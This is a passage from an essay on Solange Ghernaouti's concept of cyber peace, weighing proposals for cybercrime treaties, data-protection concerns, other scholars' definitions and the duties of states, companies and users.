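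The Convention's history adds to the suspicion. Russia started the process and wanted the treaty to cover "extremism", "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities", but got a treaty on hacking and fraud, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. Russia now plans to ratify with reservations and is trying to widen the text through a supplementary protocol, which a UN meeting will consider in January 2027.

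*What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Russian draft that covers extremism, public disorder and offences involving "historical content", with a catch-all for other harmful acts committed through computers. China wants to outlaw using AI to deliberately spread false information. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint, and Britain wants proof that existing treaties leave a real gap. The Convention needs at least 60 members before they can consider adopting any protocol.

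The joint draft of 2011 has a similar weakness. It would have required countries to punish "public provocation" to terrorism, even when the message didn't directly advocate an attack. Schjolberg and Ghernaouti-Hélie acknowledged that governments had never agreed on a definition of terrorism, and their Article 1 would have let each country choose its own. The draft does require respect for human rights, proportionality and, where appropriate, independent supervision of the police. But it leaves the details to domestic law, which is weakest in the countries where people most need protection. In her own chapter, Ghernaouti warned that the internet allowed surveillance on a very large scale, and she wanted outsiders to be able to audit security measures.

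Supporters of the Convention answer that police need common ground, and governments at the signing ceremony repeatedly argued that it gave them a shared baseline for defining cybercrime, Tech Policy Press reported. Supporters can also point to a clause against using it to suppress free expression or peaceful assembly. They can point out, too, that repressive governments can cooperate without any treaty, while democracies that stay out lose their say in how members apply this one. These arguments are reasonable for a narrow treaty on crime but less convincing for the broad coverage Ghernaouti asked for in 2010, because each additional "cyber threat" gives a government another label to use against its opponents.

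Rules for states raise the problem of verification, because nobody could check whether governments had kept a promise not to plant destructive code in one another's power grids. A cyber treaty without inspections would probably restrain governments that care about their reputation and do little about the others. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate either. Supporters can point out that it still helped to make such weapons disreputable, but the Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme.

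Many Western governments would rather apply existing law and the voluntary norms than negotiate a new treaty. They worry that talks would take years, reopen settled points, and give Russia and China a chance to write control of information into international law. Russia and several allies proposed an outline for a binding convention on information security in 2023. Supporters of a treaty reply that the norms have not stopped attacks on hospitals and power grids, but a treaty might not stop them either, since states also break treaties.

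A better argument for a treaty is that it would give victims more ways to respond. A state harmed by a breach of a voluntary norm can respond only with lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats, whereas a treaty violation would also allow it to take countermeasures that are otherwise unlawful. This would matter more for break-ins that cause no physical damage, since governments still disagree about whether they are illegal, than for attacks that kill people, which existing law already forbids.

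## What does she mean by cyber peace, and who is responsible for it?

Ghernaouti does not define cyber peace in her articles of 2010, 2011 and 2013 or in her chapter of the book she wrote with Schjolberg, and the articles don't use the term. She mentions peace mostly in titles. The bibliography of her 2011 article gives the joint book the subtitle "a contribution for peace, justice and security in cyberspace", a phrase that belongs to both authors. The draft treaty in the book has a similar heading, but its articles are about crime and policing.

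She comes closest to defining cyber peace near the end of the 2011 article, where she wants her proposed international agency to promote a safe, trusted, secure and peaceful cyberspace. She doesn't explain how a peaceful cyberspace differs from a secure one. The rest of her writing suggests that she saw little difference and wanted much more than an absence of war between states.

In her chapter of the joint book, she wrote that cybercrime "can be defined as an information technology war". On that view, a gang that locks a hospital's files for ransom breaks the peace much as an army would. In her 2011 article, she added "white-collar war", in which a government weakens another country's companies or economy without military force. She thought this looked cleaner than ordinary war but was hypocritical. She also included propaganda, because information can be a weapon even without malicious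 code.

Including propaganda would add to the risk that governments use a broad treaty against their critics. Ghernaouti recognized part of this difficulty, noting that some people saw the work of WikiLeaks, which had published secret American files on the war in Iraq, as an act of war or terrorism, while others saw it as free expression. She did not say how to choose between these views.

Her goal was also modest. In 2010 Ghernaouti-Hélie hoped that an agreement would reduce threats and risks "to an acceptable level", which implies that some attacks would continue. Her peaceful cyberspace resembles a well-run city, where burglaries still happen but people aren't afraid to go out. She didn't say who would decide what was acceptable, and a bank might accept losses that its customers would not.

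### Personal data as merchandise

Ghernaouti also objected to the trade in personal data. Nothing online is free, she wrote in 2010, because people give up information about themselves in exchange for "free" services. She argued that this information "should never be considered as vulgar merchandise". By December 2013 she was pessimistic, writing that our behaviour, tastes and relationships had become merchandise and that digital privacy was an illusion. Edward Snowden had revealed the scale of American and British electronic surveillance six months earlier, though she didn't mention him.

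She treated this trade as a security problem because criminals can exploit the same data that advertisers use. If a shopping site keeps a record of a customer's address, bank and recent purchases, a thief who steals it can pose as the bank and write a convincing message about a payment the customer really made. A foreign intelligence service could search the same records for officials with money troubles.

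Ghernaouti's other objection was about power. In her chapter for Schjolberg and Ghernaouti-Hélie, she complained that some companies gathered huge amounts of personal information without independent oversight, and that users often didn't know how it was used, even when they had consented. She called data protection a condition of free speech and democracy, and thought large public and private organisations tended to see it as a nuisance. In 2013 she added that individuals and states were losing control over their own data because some companies and criminals were growing stronger.

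Her criticism of these companies is convincing, but the data trade is harder to see as a breach of the peace. A shop that tracks its customers with their informed consent and keeps the records safe may be intrusive, but it isn't attacking anyone. Ordinary law can also deal with much of the problem. Since 2018, European Union regulators have been able to fine companies up to 4% of their worldwide annual turnover for serious violations of EU data-protection rules. Adding the data trade to talks about attacks on power grids would make a treaty harder to agree, especially for the United States, where many of the largest data collectors are based.

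### Two other accounts of cyber peace

Henning Wegener, a retired German ambassador who had worked on disarmament and at NATO, tried to define cyber peace in a chapter of ITU's *The Quest for Cyber Peace* (2010). He first described peace in general as "a wholesome state of tranquillity", free of disorder, violence and indirect constraints. He wanted cyber peace to be the main principle of a "universal order of cyberspace". He admitted that his definition could not be watertight, and used six principles to make it more specific. The World Federation of Scientists had adopted these at Erice, in Sicily, in August 2009.

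Under the Erice principles, countries should fight crime by harmonising their laws and helping one another's investigators. The principles cover surveillance less directly. They include respect for privacy and allow limits on the flow of information only where these are necessary and open to legal review. Wegener wrote a separate chapter on government censorship. The principles also oppose the exploitation of users, but only "through violence or degradation", which would not cover selling a shopper's profile. Ghernaouti's idea of peace covers a wider range of exploitation.

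Wegener says more than Ghernaouti about what a peaceful government should do, including after an attack. He rejects traditional deterrence, which she had called a proven defence. In the French edition, *En quête de la cyberpaix* (Touré, 2011), he asks governments to concentrate on defence and quick repairs, to delay any response until they have a better idea of who attacked them, and to spare the networks that people need to survive. He doesn't rule out striking back, but he also suggests that governments promise not to strike first and not to attack one another's critical infrastructure.

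One can support cyber peace without supporting a cyberspace treaty. Jody Westby led the scientists' panel with Wegener and had sat on an ITU expert group with Ghernaouti, but in the same ITU volume she called the idea of a grand treaty "nonsense". She argued that treaties take too long and that governments should instead amend the UN Charter, the NATO treaty and the laws of war. But amending the Charter is unlikely to be much quicker, because two-thirds of UN members must ratify any change, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

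The researcher Camille François gives a different account in an interview published by Shackelford, Douzet and Ankersen (2022) in *Reflections and Research Notes*. She defines cyber peace as the set of norms and behaviours that "we want democratic societies to observe in cyberspace", in war and outside it. She had noticed that governments wrote at length about using cyber power in wartime but very little about using it in peacetime, when most incidents happen.

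Surveillance is central to François's account. She worked on the warnings Google sends to people, typically politicians, journalists and activists, when state-sponsored hackers target their accounts. She also wants rules for companies that sell hacking tools. She doesn't discuss ordinary fraud or the trade in personal data. She thinks the biggest threat to cyber peace is the habit of answering every incident with offensive measures.

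The interviewer asked Ghernaouti whether non-democracies could take part, and she didn't answer directly. Democracies could probably agree on François's norms more easily than the whole United Nations could agree on her treaty. But that agreement would leave out several of the governments that Western countries most often accuse of cyberattacks.

### The Geneva Declaration of Cyberspace

In a September 2017 profile, Brocard quotes one sentence from Ghernaouti about the declaration she was campaigning for. She said that, as with the climate and the environment, we must think about "what kind of cyberspace we would like to hand down to our children". Brocard's own summary describes the declaration as a statement of users' rights and limits on conduct, but it doesn't list the rights or specify whether the limits would apply to governments, companies or both.

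She may have had in mind rights like those in her 2011 chapter, where she wrote that large-scale digital surveillance threatened freedom of speech, association and movement online, as well as access to knowledge and respect for private life. She probably meant the limits to apply to companies too, since Brocard mentions her concern about what computer conglomerates were doing to privacy.

The comparison with the environment works well for personal data. A company can cheaply collect information about a child, who may be harmed by it twenty years later. As Ghernaouti put it in 2011, servers never forget. She also meant the comparison partly literally, pointing out in 2013 that cyberspace consumes a great deal of energy and produces waste. But a court can order a company to delete its files within days, whereas carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. Climate diplomacy isn't an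 encouraging model either, since global emissions have risen a long way since governments signed a climate convention in 1992.

Governments had already adopted a Geneva Declaration of Principles at the World Summit on the Information Society in 2003. According to ICT4Peace's *Navigating the Digital Frontier*, it applied existing human rights and ethical standards to the digital world. Ghernaouti wanted a new text, but Brocard doesn't report what she thought the 2003 declaration lacked.

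Her project is also easy to confuse with Microsoft's, from the same year. Microsoft's *A Digital Geneva Convention to protect cyberspace* calls for a legally binding agreement to protect the public from attacks by states. The name recalls the Geneva Conventions, which protect civilians in war. Microsoft wanted to restrain governments, and its short statement doesn't cover what businesses may do with their customers' data. Ghernaouti's declaration also dealt with the rights of users. However, Microsoft's proposal was closer in legal form to the treaty she had demanded in 2010 than her own declaration was.

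### Who has to do what?

Ghernaouti gives almost everyone some responsibility for a peaceful cyberspace. In 2011 she wrote that no white paper or military doctrine can make up for a lack of individual and collective responsibility in society, or of good partnerships between companies and the state.

Governments have to cooperate and close digital havens, which are places where computer crime is legal. In her chapter of the joint book, she calls them "digital paradises" and includes countries that can't enforce their laws. The wider definition is more useful, because a law achieves little if the police have no one who can examine a hard disk.

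The idea of a haven combines two different problems. In 2000 the Philippines had no law against what the author of the ILOVEYOU virus had done, so prosecutors dropped the charges. The country had gained nothing from being a haven and passed a law within weeks of the outbreak. Russia has had laws against hacking since the 1990s, but criminal gangs there have worked largely undisturbed as long as they attacked foreigners. Only Russia closely resembles a tax haven, which is lax on purpose. Training and model laws can help a country like the Philippines in 2000, but they won't change the mind of a government that finds its hackers useful.

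Safe havens for cybercriminals, such as Russia, can also endanger peace between states. *Cybercrime*, a paper from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, reports that President Biden responded to a ransomware attack by hinting at cyberattacks on Russian infrastructure if more attacks followed. A few weeks later he spoke of a possible "real shooting war". This supports Ghernaouti's decision to include crime in her idea of peace.

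Westby proposed a penalty for countries that act as havens for cybercriminals. If a country refused to join an agreement on investigating cybercrime, other countries could block its internet traffic, and it would have no legal grounds to object. But blocking a whole country would also punish its doctors and dissidents, and its hackers could route their attacks through other countries.

In her chapter in Schjolberg and Ghernaouti-Hélie, Ghernaouti wrote that developed countries had a duty to pass on knowledge and skills to poorer ones, and that everyone should be able to afford a minimum level of security. Otherwise a "security divide" would add to the existing gap in access to technology. It is also in rich countries' own interest to help, because attackers can use a badly protected network in one country to reach victims in another. She did not say how much the help would cost or who would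 pay.

Ghernaouti argued that companies should sell products that untrained people can understand and configure, and that individuals should protect their computers and be careful about what they publish. But she accepted that awareness was not enough, and that people needed the tools and means to act responsibly.

Duties shared this widely are easy to neglect. Research ICT Africa's *The negotiations for a global cybercrime convention* (2023) describes cyber safety as a public good, because everyone benefits when someone prevents or prosecutes cybercrime. That also gives everyone a reason to leave the work to others.

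In October 2016, for example, attackers used Mirai, a network of hijacked cameras and home routers, to make Twitter, Netflix and other sites hard to reach for hours. Its malware got into the devices by trying factory passwords such as "admin". By Ghernaouti's standards, the owners should have changed the passwords, the manufacturers should have designed safer products, and governments should have educated the public and pursued the attackers.

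No court was going to punish hundreds of thousands of camera owners, most of whom never knew that anything had happened. The manufacturers were far fewer and could fix the problem before selling the devices. Since April 2024, British law has banned easily guessed default passwords on most internet-connected consumer devices, with fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue. A regulator can check compliance by buying a camera and trying to log in.

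A treaty would normally bind only states, so governments would have to agree on such rules and commit to imposing them on companies. *Global re-framing of cybercrime* argues that a universal formula against cybercrime would fail because states lack a shared commitment to basic rules of conduct, although it finds that protection from cybercrime is becoming a common interest. Product safety may be one of the easier places to start, since few governments want their citizens to own insecure cameras.

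The duty to behave responsibly online is much harder to enforce. Ghernaouti admitted in 2011 that it was very difficult to evaluate whether a "cybersecurity culture" was working. Inspectors could count the lessons a country gave its schoolchildren, but not how many of the children became more careful about opening attachments.
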